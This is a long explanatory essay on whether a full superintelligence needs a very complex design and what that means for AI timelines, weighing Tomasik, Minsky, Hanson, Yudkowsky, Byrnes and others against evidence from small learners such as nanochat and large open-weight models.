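# Whether a full superintelligence requires a very complex design, and what that implies for timelines

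## What the claim says and what "complex design" can mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Forecasts of when somebody will build one differ by decades, and part of the disagreement is about how complex the design must be. A superintelligence might need only a few good ideas and a great deal of computing power, in which case it could come soon, or it might need thousands of specialised mechanisms that each require their own research, which could take much longer.

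Brian Tomasik, who writes on ethics and reducing suffering, leans toward a long timeline for superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he writes that a full-fledged superintelligence "probably requires very complex design". But he adds in the same sentence that it may be possible to build a "seed AI", a comparatively simple system that improves itself, or builds successors, until it reaches superintelligence.

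Tomasik began the essay in May 2014 and last updated it in January 2019, when the best-known AI successes were programs that played Atari games, Go and poker. The sentence about design comes from a chapter on whether the human brain is fundamentally simple or complex. With its qualification, it describes the finished superintelligence and leaves open how much of it human engineers would have to work out. Someone could accept it and still expect a small team to write a small program that did the rest. Tomasik doubts this because he expects designers to retune the system at each stage of its growth, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

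He argues that if much of human intelligence is finely tuned, special-purpose machinery, "takeoff" will be slower, because tuning takes time and experiment. Takeoff usually means the period between roughly human-level AI and full superintelligence, but he also uses the word more loosely, writing that a slow takeoff toward the human level is already happening. His argument therefore also applies to timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a given level.

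### Superintelligence, human-level AI and transformative AI

A full superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. A human-level AI can do practically every cognitive task about as well as a capable human. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it is superintelligent.

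The words "practically every" matter because AI may surpass the best humans at different tasks on different dates. If so, full superintelligence would arrive only near the last of those dates, whereas transformative AI would require only that the tasks machines do well be numerous and valuable enough to remake the economy. A system that wrote software, analysed laboratory data and kept accounts at a hundredth of the human cost, but was hopeless at negotiation, would fail the test for human-level AI and might still be transformative.

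Tomasik accepts this, and expects partial versions of general AI to upend society many times before anyone completes a fully human-level one, with human labour and narrow software filling in for the missing components. A reader can therefore consistently agree with him about superintelligence and expect an upheaval soon.

The two dates can still move together. Suppose reliable planning over several months requires a lot of design work that nobody has done, and most valuable jobs require such planning. The missing work would then delay transformative AI as well as full superintelligence. Whether a complex design delays transformative AI depends on which abilities the missing parts support.

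### The learner, the trained model and the deployed system

The "complex design" could belong to the learner, the trained model or the deployed system, which are easy to confuse. The learner is the program that does the learning, including the network architecture and the training code, before it has seen any data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program performs well. The trained model is the learner with its finished weights. The deployed system is the trained model together with the tools, memory and software that companies put around it. This software, called a harness, feeds the model information, manages its memory and runs its actions. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) points out that the behaviour of a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends on these surroundings as well as on the language model.

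These objects differ enormously in size. One example of a learner is *nanochat*, a public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers every step from raw text to a chatbot on a web page. Willison (2025) puts it at around 8,000 lines of code. Running it for four hours on rented hardware costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. Running it for twelve hours produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

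The line count somewhat understates the program's complexity, because nanochat relies on PyTorch, a large library for neural-network computation. Karpathy has also written microgpt, a 200-line version that uses no such library. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) quotes his description: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The word "just" is open to dispute, because a learner too slow to get through its training data is of no practical use. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who holds that coping with limited time and memory is critical to intelligence. If Goertzel is right, the code that makes learning fast is part of the design, and 200 lines is an undercount.

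Kimi K3 is an example of a trained model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 with its weights open for anyone to download, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then. (Mistral Large 4, reported in October by Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, is newer and smaller.) Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*), and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Nanochat's code takes up about a third of a megabyte, assuming forty characters a line, so Kimi K3's weights take up between four and five million times as much space.

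That ratio compares two different projects, and nanochat could not have produced Kimi K3. Moonshot's learner contains a good deal more design, including 93 layers with two kinds of attention mechanism and a routing scheme that picks 16 of 896 specialised subnetworks for each piece of text. But even if Moonshot's training code ran to a million lines, the weights would still be about 39,000 times larger, and no engineer chose them one by one. A bigger trained model also doesn't require a proportionally bigger learner. In a forum post, *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), Karpathy describes language models as a family controlled by a single dial, the amount of computation one wishes to pay for.

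Harnesses vary more than anything else on the list. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering*. OpenAI's Codex CLI has about 1.1 million lines, while the core of mini-SWE-agent, an academic baseline, has about 100. Claude Code has roughly 512,000 lines, according to press reports on an accidental publication of its code cited in *SDAD* (2026). Barbaste and colleagues warn that such counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

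The number of lines in a harness, even a million, is a poor guide to how much ability the code adds. Barbaste and colleagues find that most of the code in the commercial products serves safety, user experience and extensibility. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in the company's own harness and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, though this is only one model on one benchmark. Some harness code does add ability. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which better tools, supporting software and long-term memory raised an agent's performance.

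### Measuring complexity

Counting lines or bytes can overstate complexity because a long object can be repetitive. Kolmogorov complexity is a better measure. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. (The choice of programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount.) For example, the Python program `print("0" * 1000000)` produces a string of a million zeros but is only twenty characters, or 160 bits, long, so the string has very low complexity despite its length.

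If a million coin flips are recorded as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. This is because there are 2^n possible records of n flips, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits. Each program produces at most one record, so fewer than one record in 2^k has a program that short. With k = 20, fewer than one record in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

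The learner, the training data and a list of the random choices made during training together describe a trained model completely, because rerunning the training with them reproduces the model exactly. The model's Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot exceed that of these ingredients together by more than a few bits of instructions. Since the learner is tiny by comparison, nearly all the complexity in a very complex trained model must have come from the data and the random choices.

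Tomasik's argument depends on how much work it takes to find something or get it right, and Kolmogorov complexity still doesn't measure that. The coin flips have almost the highest complexity possible for their length, even though nobody designed them. A twenty-character password has very low complexity, but an outsider could spend longer than the age of the universe guessing it.

The relevant quantity is design complexity, meaning the amount of detail that a designer, human or machine, has to get right, as distinct from detail learned from data. It has no agreed unit, and the boundary between the two kinds of detail is not sharp. A team that selects and corrects training examples by hand is doing design work, even though the results enter the system as data. But the distinction is clear enough to separate a trivial reading of the original claim from a controversial one. The claim is trivial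 if "complex design" covers everything inside the trained model, because Kimi K3 already has a terabyte and a half of such detail, which its makers did not have to invent piece by piece. It is controversial if the phrase covers only what designers must get right, and a learner written in a few thousand lines of code counts at least somewhat against it.

### From complexity to a late date

Spelled out, the argument that superintelligence will be slow to arrive because its design is complex has three premises:

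- Detail premise: a full superintelligence needs a great deal of design detail.
- Cost premise: getting that detail right takes a great deal of research effort.
- Duration premise: that much effort takes a long time.

The detail premise fails if the complexity of a superintelligence would be mostly in its learned weights. To support a conclusion about timelines, the premise must also be limited to the detail still missing, because even a very complex design would cause little delay if engineers had already finished most of it.

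The cost premise concerns how much research effort each piece of the design takes. Some of that effort goes into insights, meaning new ideas about method that raise what AI systems can do with the same computing power and data, and some goes into plain tuning. Tuning may come to require little effort. According to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, a software vendor's guide, an AI agent that tested changes to nanochat on small models cut the full training time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours. This is a modest example, and the setting was favourable because each trial took five minutes and ended in a clear score. Details whose benefits show up only in a full-scale run lasting months would take far more time and computing power to find, whether people or AI systems did the searching.

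Even if Tomasik's critics are right to reject the detail premise, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is near. A short program, like a short password, can be very hard to find. A simple design that depends on one undiscovered insight might arrive later than a complicated design that engineers already know how to build.

The duration premise converts an amount of work into a number of years, and the conversion rate is not fixed. A job of 100,000 researcher-years would take 10,000 researchers a decade. Ten times as many researchers could finish it in a year, but only if the work divided perfectly, which research seldom does. Tomasik guesses that ten to fifty times more funding would speed up AI research at least tenfold. He also concedes that once digital minds take over the research, progress that feels slow to them could look extremely fast to people, because the machines run much faster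 than brains. This weakens his case for a slow takeoff more than his case for a late start, since digital researchers of human ability won't be available until human-level AI exists.

### Four views

Opinion falls into roughly four camps, which disagree over different premises. Tomasik and the economist Robin Hanson see intelligence as a large collection of special parts that people must build and tune one at a time, and on that view all three premises look plausible. Others believe that intelligence has a compact core nobody has found yet, so the date depends on when someone discovers it and hardly at all on how much detail the design needs. Believers in scale think that today's simple learning methods will suffice with enough computing power and data, so little design work remains. Others grant that the finished superintelligence would be very complex but expect a simple starting system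 to build it, a hope that Tomasik traces to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to program a child's mind and then educate it.

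## The view that intelligence is many special parts built one at a time

In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT's AI laboratory built a robot that looked at a structure of children's building blocks through a camera and copied it with a mechanical hand. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. No single method of seeing worked well. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how this work led Minsky to the best-known statement of the view that intelligence is a large collection of special parts.

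In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argues that a mind consists of many simple processes, which he calls agents. Each is about as complicated as a small piece of a computer program, and none is intelligent by itself. When somebody recognises an apple, for example, one agent switches on others that separately represent its colour, shape, taste and price. Another kind of agent, the K-line, reactivates the agents that helped to solve a similar problem earlier. "The trick is that there is no trick," he writes in the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*. He thinks people cope so well because they have many imperfect methods and can switch to another when one fails.

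Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, so it has had little testing as engineering. The lesson of the block robot may also reflect how people wrote software at the time. Programmers wrote each routine by hand, and routines that used several kinds of evidence at once were hard to write.

### Specialised machinery in animals and people

Evolutionary psychologists reach a similar view by asking what natural selection would have favoured. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) describe the mind as a varied collection of mechanisms that evolved to solve problems hunter-gatherers repeatedly faced, such as recognising faces, avoiding disease and finding a mate. People overlook these mechanisms because they work without effort. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares such a mind to a Swiss Army knife, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's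 *Evolutionary Psychology*.

The argument starts from the observation that different problems often need incompatible solutions. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because climbing a tree is a good response to a leopard but a bad one to an eagle. If they had only one call, the monkeys that heard it would not know what to do. As Buller (2000) describes the next step, if a solution to one problem could not have transferred to another, each problem would have selected for its own mechanism.

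Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, go further and argue that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved. Learning by trial and error requires a definition of error, and for an evolving animal that definition changes from one part of life to another. For example, avoiding sex with relatives helps an animal's genes spread, but refusing to help relatives hinders their spread.

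They also argue that some useful rules are impossible to learn in a lifetime. Their example is Hamilton's rule, under which a tendency to help relatives will spread if C < rB. C is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, B is the benefit to the relative's, and r is the chance that the relative shares the tendency, which is one half for a full brother. Suppose helping her brother would lower a girl's reproduction by 3 units and raise his by 4. She shouldn't help, because 3 is more than half of 4. But selection will have shaped her brother to want her help whenever half of C is less than B, and their mother to want it whenever C is less than B. With these numbers both will urge her to help, so a girl who learned from her family would learn the wrong rule.

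Their remaining reason is combinatorial explosion. A system with no built-in guidance has to consider every option, and ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans.

These are good reasons to expect specialised machinery in animals, but much weaker reasons to expect it in AI. Ten billion plans are too many only for a system that examines them one by one. A neural network's training program instead calculates, after each batch of examples, how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights together. The point about lifetimes depends on reproductive success being the goal, but an AI developer can choose a goal that a program can score immediately, such as predicting the next word of a text. A language model can also learn that snakes are dangerous from what people have written, without natural selection.

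Even for human minds, the argument may not show that the machinery is separate. Samuels, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, contrasts the modular mind with one that holds specialised knowledge, like a library, but reasons with it using general mechanisms. With the second kind of mind, a child could be born wary of snakes without a separate device for thinking about them. The difference matters for AI because a system can learn specialised knowledge from data, while engineers might have to build specialised devices. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still counted the belief that learning is mainly general-purpose among the defective assumptions of the social sciences.

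Noam Chomsky makes a related case from animal navigation. In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), an interview for *The Atlantic*, he endorses neuroscientist Randy Gallistel's view that brain researchers have focused too much on finding learned associations and should start from the tasks an animal performs. According to Gizmodo's report on the interview, Chomsky wants researchers to identify the computation first, then an algorithm for it, and then the mechanism in the brain.

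Ants, for instance, do path integration: they keep a running total of the distance and direction of every leg of a journey. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest and can head straight back. If it has never taken the direct route before, it can't have learned it by association, so something in its nervous system must do the equivalent of adding vectors.

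Chomsky's older argument about language has the same form. The speech children hear fits many possible grammars, so they must be born with limits on which grammars they consider. Language models are evidence that engineers don't need to build such limits into an AI system. Nanochat's code contains no rules of grammar, yet the trained model can hold a conversation. The model needs far more words than any child hears, so children may still rely on inborn limits.

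### Details against architecture

Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, bases his version of this view on his experience with software. Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes Hanson's blog post "I Still Don't Get Foom", which discusses the idea that one AI project might suddenly outpace the rest of the world. Hanson writes that he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting a lot of detail right mattered far more in most big systems.

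Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, and guesses that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules. He thinks a project could become much better at learning in general only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is too much for a small team. He admired Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AIs learn slowly "mainly because they know so little", according to an account by Hanson that a commenter quotes on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

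Hanson could be right that detail matters more than architecture, but systems might learn that detail from data instead of needing people to build it in. Tomasik says that in his experience, machine-learning algorithms matter less than the data they learn from. Someone who expects today's methods to succeed at larger scale could agree with Tomasik and with Hanson's claim about detail.

Pinker doubts that "intelligence" names any single thing that engineers could increase. In an exchange Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he thinks the common factor is only a statistical summary, like a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but that doesn't explain how an engine works. His practical example is driving,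 which has simple goals and only three kinds of control, but had still not been solved despite enormous investment. The successes came from engineering aimed at driving, and he asks readers to imagine repeating that effort for every other task.

Aaronson replies that someone in the nineteenth century could have mocked the digital computer in the same way, for supposedly combining letters, music, bookkeeping and physics in one device. The comparison shows that a general machine can exist, but it is less useful for estimating timelines, because programmers had to write separate software for each use, over decades. The evidence from driving is similarly mixed. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, sooner than Pinker's "years if not decades" might suggest, but its engineers spent well over a decade on that one task.

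Tomasik's own argument begins with Microsoft Office, which he thinks has thousands of developers even though it is far simpler than a mammalian brain. He then cites the software engineer Fred Brooks, who claimed in "No Silver Bullet" (1986) that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Brooks reasoned that better tools remove only the difficulties that tools cause, not the complexity of the problem itself. Tomasik also cites Wirth's law, the observation that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, as a reminder of how quickly complexity can grow.

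Fine-tuning parts takes time because they affect one another. In a system with thirty on-off settings, an engineer can find the best combination with about thirty tests if each setting helps or harms regardless of the others. If the settings interact in arbitrary ways, the engineer might have to try all 2^30 combinations, more than a billion. Real systems fall somewhere in between, but each test of a large AI system can take weeks.

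One weakness of the Office comparison is that programmers wrote Office line by line, whereas much of a brain's detail comes from experience, so a brain could be far more complex and still require less design. Tomasik replies that digestion, bones and muscles are also extremely complex and finely tuned, and few people think they develop through learning, so much of the brain's basic architecture might be hard-coded too. This is a fair reason to keep the possibility open, but brains, unlike bones, have to adapt to tasks like calculus and chess.

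If Hanson and Tomasik are right, superintelligence is probably a long way off. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Tomasik gave a roughly 75% chance of human-level AI within about 300 years, assuming no major disaster. Both estimates predate the current generation of AI systems.

Progress should also be gradual, with plenty of warning. Hanson points out that most innovation consists of many small improvements and that, judging by citations, no academic field advances mainly through a few giant papers. In a simple model, having more parts also makes the total time easier to forecast. If engineers finish N parts one after another, and the time each takes is drawn independently from the same exponential distribution, the typical forecast error is 1/√N of the total time, or 1% for 10,000 parts. But a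 forecaster would first have to know how many parts there were and how fast work was going, and Hanson concedes that nobody has a good sense of how much research remains.

AI tools might speed up the work, but perhaps less than one would hope. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster and the rest continued at the old pace, the project would go only about nine times faster.

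### A handful of missing parts

Someone who rejects the thousands of modules can still think that several important parts are missing. Tomasik quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who said in 2017 that AI needed "at least half a dozen major breakthroughs". Russell complained, among other things, that neural networks lacked the expressive power of programming languages and of systems that reason with explicit facts.

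Some of that gap has closed unexpectedly. A coding agent can write a program, run it and query a database, so the deployed system has the expressive power of a programming language even if the network inside it does not. Tomasik's list of missing abilities included choosing which skill to use for a larger goal, planning at several levels of detail, and common sense. Coding agents now at least partly do the first two. But there is no agreed list of breakthroughs, so nobody can say how many of Russell's half-dozen remain.

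Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a modular design in 2022, with separate components for tasks such as perception, short-term memory and predicting the effects of actions. Engineers would choose and connect the components, but most of them would learn their contents. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In his paper on what biology can teach cognitive science, he treats modularity and symbol manipulation as separate questions and argues for a compromise on each.

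A short list of missing parts doesn't imply a date centuries away. Six breakthroughs could take fifty years, or several teams could find them within a few years. Their timing would also be harder to predict. In the model above, the typical error with six parts is 41% of the total time, compared with 1% with 10,000 parts. If the last missing part made all the others much more useful, there might also be less warning than Hanson expects.

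### Whether engineers must build each part

Even if a finished mind has thousands of specialised parts, engineers wouldn't necessarily have to build them one at a time. According to Cosmides and Tooby, a single process, natural selection, produced all the specialised mechanisms in the human mind. Minsky also leaves room for learning, since he says that people develop many methods of their own in addition to those that evolved.

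Michael Nielsen makes a similar reply to Minsky in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The brain has many regions with different functions, but they may arise from common principles, just as one law of gravity explains the different motions of planets and comets. Nielsen admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

AI offers more direct examples. Kimi K3's designers gave it hundreds of specialised subnetworks, but training determined what each one does. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player used one learning program for dozens of games, where an older approach would have needed a program for each. However, it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, until researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

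Tomasik acknowledges that a simple algorithm might tune all the details by itself, but he guesses that it would need an enormous amount of computing power, since evolution took millions of years to tune the brain. Evolution is a poor guide to how much is needed, because most of the selection on our mammalian ancestors was for traits other than intelligence, as he says elsewhere in the essay. A training program can use all its computing power to develop the abilities its designers want.

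Tomasik's point about culture is harder to answer. People learn mathematics and programming without genetic change, which looks like evidence for a general learner. Tomasik replies that they depend on a vast stock of specialised methods that earlier generations worked out by trial and error. He adds that one person raised alone could not discover general relativity. An AI system can get much of this stock from books and the internet. But to go far beyond the best humans in every field, it would need methods that nobody has written down. Even if no engineer had to design those methods, finding them could require slow experiments.

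Cosmides and Tooby's point about error also has a counterpart in AI. A training program can check millions of attempts at writing software by running tests, but there is no equally quick way to check whether a treaty is good or a ten-year research plan is the right one. Engineers may have to build separate examples, tests and practice environments for such abilities. That would be special-purpose design work even if a single learner acquired every skill, and it could delay full superintelligence until long after AI had mastered easily scored tasks.

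## The view that a compact principle of intelligence is still to be found

If intelligence rests on a few general principles, most of that special-purpose work may become unnecessary once somebody discovers them. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, said half-jokingly that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. He still expected a lot of engineering. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, so three-tenths of it would be a team of more than 30,000.

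Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, quote McCarthy's remark and build a framework for forecasting around it. They use "intelligibility of intelligence" to mean how far a few simple principles, like those of physics, can account for efficient general-purpose intelligence. The Swiss Army knife picture of the mind is at the low end of their scale. They specify "efficient" because mathematicians already know very short programs that could learn almost anything, but these can't be run in practice because they need unlimited computing power.

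### What intelligibility predicts

Salamon and colleagues argue that a person's view of intelligibility should shape several other expectations about AI:

| | High intelligibility | Low intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Route to human-level AI | A conceptual breakthrough | Special-case techniques or hardware, added gradually |
| Warning beforehand | Little | More, because progress is gradual |
| Use of neuroscience | Researchers grasp why the brain works before they can emulate a whole one | Researchers copy the brain's heuristics |
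| Growth past the human level | Perhaps sudden | Gradual |
| Safety | People may understand a powerful design well enough to show that it is safe | The design is too complicated for proofs or advance control |

A breakthrough might come with little warning, because a system without the central idea might do little of interest, and outsiders would see few signs of progress until someone found that idea. Growth past the human level could be sudden because superhuman AI systems would be much better than people at designing still better algorithms. Greater intelligence would presumably help less if progress required thousands of separate adjustments, each with its own experiments.

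Today's language models don't fit either column. Their learning algorithms are short programs, which suggests high intelligibility, but their abilities have grown with hardware and nobody fully understands the trained models, which suggests low intelligibility. The framework doesn't distinguish the learning algorithm from the trained model, and a simple algorithm can produce a model that is very hard to understand. Even if somebody found a compact principle, the systems built on it might be too opaque to prove safe.

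The paper's evidence modestly favours intelligibility. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution can increase intelligence simply by enlarging a brain. It could not do so if greater intelligence always required new special-case tricks, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the numbers in the second half. The evidence from human culture is more mixed. Simple general inventions like the scientific method and market economics made communities more capable, but so did specific ones like potato farming and plastics. AI research had also advanced through both general methods, such as networks for reasoning about probabilities, and special tricks, such as Google's PageRank.

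Salamon and colleagues call this evidence "extremely preliminary", and some of it supports a rival view equally well. If a larger brain of the same design is smarter, AI may need more hardware rather than an undiscovered principle.

### Yudkowsky and the missing insights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson about sudden takeoff, thinks a few deep insights into intelligence matter more than many well-tuned parts. In the scenario he used to defend, a small team with little computing power finds the right design, and the system then improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes this scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). As he understands Yudkowsky's reasoning, human brains are very inefficient and human institutions are worse, so AI systems should become far better than people at AI research.

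That would explain why growth is fast once an AI system can do good research, but it gives much less reason to think that people are only a few insights away from building such a system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, has also cited Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group would build advanced AI as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement, since large companies built today's leading systems.

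The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes no position on whether an insight is missing. The page *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* gives three examples of insights that opened up new abilities: those behind AlexNet, which transformed image recognition in 2012; AlphaZero, which mastered go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm; and ChatGPT. AI may need more ideas like these, or minor adjustments to current techniques may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how long it would take to overcome any remaining obstacles.

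They still expect researchers to succeed, partly because the field has grown. In 2025 it had about six times as many research teams as in 2012 and more than twenty times the private investment. Their examples show that AI researchers can get past obstacles that once looked serious. But the examples are all successes, and one of them, getting computers to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, took decades. They are therefore better evidence that somebody will find the next insight than that it will come by any particular date.

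### Byrnes's argument for a new learning method

Byrnes believes that an insight is still missing. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever extra training or software people give them. In June 2025, he thought no AI system was close to writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people do such things without an outside intelligence assigning their tasks. But he says he won't argue for the limit on language models in the post, so a reader who expects them to keep improving can reject his conclusion from the start.

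He thinks a better learning method exists because people already have one. He argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple, since it fits in the genome and changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. A person can also learn industrial design, or how to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, without any change to the brain's design.

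Byrnes thinks copies of one future AI design will learn each job as people do, so AI won't need to be adapted to each industry. Economists, as he describes them, expect engineers to do that adapting, while researchers who focus on language models expect AI systems to take it over. Byrnes's single design is almost the reverse of Hanson's thousands of modules.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom come from sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but he cites wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions. He also points to the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

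The most unusual part of his argument is that it would take very little research to get from the first impressive version of the new method to full superintelligence. He estimates zero to 30 person-years, so 15 people could do it in two years at most. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about AI systems taking over AI research, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

The argument for this small number begins with how language models learn. In Byrnes's account, they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but does little to help them go beyond what people know. A brain-like learner would not imitate this way. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means rather than just repeating it. Children without a grammatical language to copy can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

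Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, which started from scratch and became strong by playing against itself. Such a learner doesn't start with human knowledge, so it is hard to bring even to a useful level. But he thinks the problems that keep it from being useful are the same ones that keep it from superintelligence. By the time it could do impressive things that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all of those problems. They could then make it faster, enlarge it, copy it or combine what the copies had learned.

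Byrnes therefore expects this stage to last two years at most, and possibly no longer than a single training run. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, though in practice researchers would probably use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think the system would have to improve itself for takeoff to be sudden.

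He challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive work yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. In a footnote he allows that there might be 10,000 small bottlenecks, which is roughly what Hanson would say, and answers by pointing back to the simple core. Someone who doubts that the core is simple therefore has little reason to accept his low estimate of the remaining research.

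### Objections to a sudden arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, questions whether a simple core implies a short research programme. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that a 30-page guide could explain much of the core of modern language models, but that reaching today's systems still took years of research. Byrnes returned to this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which discusses estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. He argues that the usual explanation, many small algorithmic improvements, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks it reflects language models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system would not share. The two may differ in this way, but nobody has built a brain-like system, so there is no record of how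 many improvements it would need.

Greenblatt also expects people to combine the new method with imitation. An early version too weak to learn everything from scratch might become useful sooner with the help of human text or an existing language model, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes replies that a person would understand less if a module made her automatically repeat what others said. He adds that a mixture no better than a language model would not contradict his estimate, because the period he estimates begins only when the method does something language models can't.

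Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, and that developers only have to find some way of using the data, even if it doesn't resemble how a brain learns. This seems the better argument, because companies would have a strong incentive to try every combination that made a promising method profitable sooner.

The comparison with AlphaZero also supports Byrnes less than it seems to. Go and chess programs took many years to progress from weak human play to champion level. For AlphaZero, Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power produced an improvement of two to four standard deviations of human playing ability. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times more computing power. He expects a slower rate, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, when AI systems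 match top humans in general. At that rate, the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. The first version of a new method might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would need time to close the gap. Large companies could run this version long before it became efficient enough for a small group to run. He gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI.

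Another commenter argues that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's learning method combines, say, 20 innovations, a system with only some of them should already do something worthwhile, and finding the rest could take a lot of work. Byrnes replies that a partial system might work but be worse than language models at everything it does. A further comment compares the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

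Both orders of discovery are possible, so the brain's existence doesn't settle how sudden the arrival would be. It shows that some learning method can produce human abilities, but we can infer little from it about how useful incomplete versions of that method would be to engineers.

One commenter in the thread doubts that the core is missing. Several network architectures now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, which suggests to this commenter that most gains come from scale. In the commenter's view, people may have overlooked the simple core because they expected something more elegant than a plain network trained on a huge amount of data. Another commenter replies that the architectures may perform alike because the whole approach has a common limit.

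### How short the program could be

Nielsen takes a middle position in the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He favours the view that a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, partly because a rough calculation from the genome suggests to him that people could understand the brain's basic principles. But his main reason is that optimism leads to better research. Someone who believes in a simple answer will try bold ideas and may learn something valuable even if the belief is wrong. This argument is a good reason to look for a simple algorithm without being evidence that one exists.

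Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI, by which he means a machine that at least matches human thought. He hopes the search will teach researchers enough to write a longer one. He also recalls a heated 1980s debate about AI in which the mathematician Jack Schwartz said that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen thinks this is about right, because he believes AI depends on simple, powerful ideas but will need many of them. He is much less optimistic than McCarthy, though neither expects engineers to build thousands of separate modules.

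It isn't clear what would prove Nielsen wrong about the thousand lines. Karpathy's microgpt is a complete learner in 200 lines. If someone made the same algorithm run faster and trained it on vastly more data until it matched human thought, the learner might still be a short program, but the trained model would be enormous.

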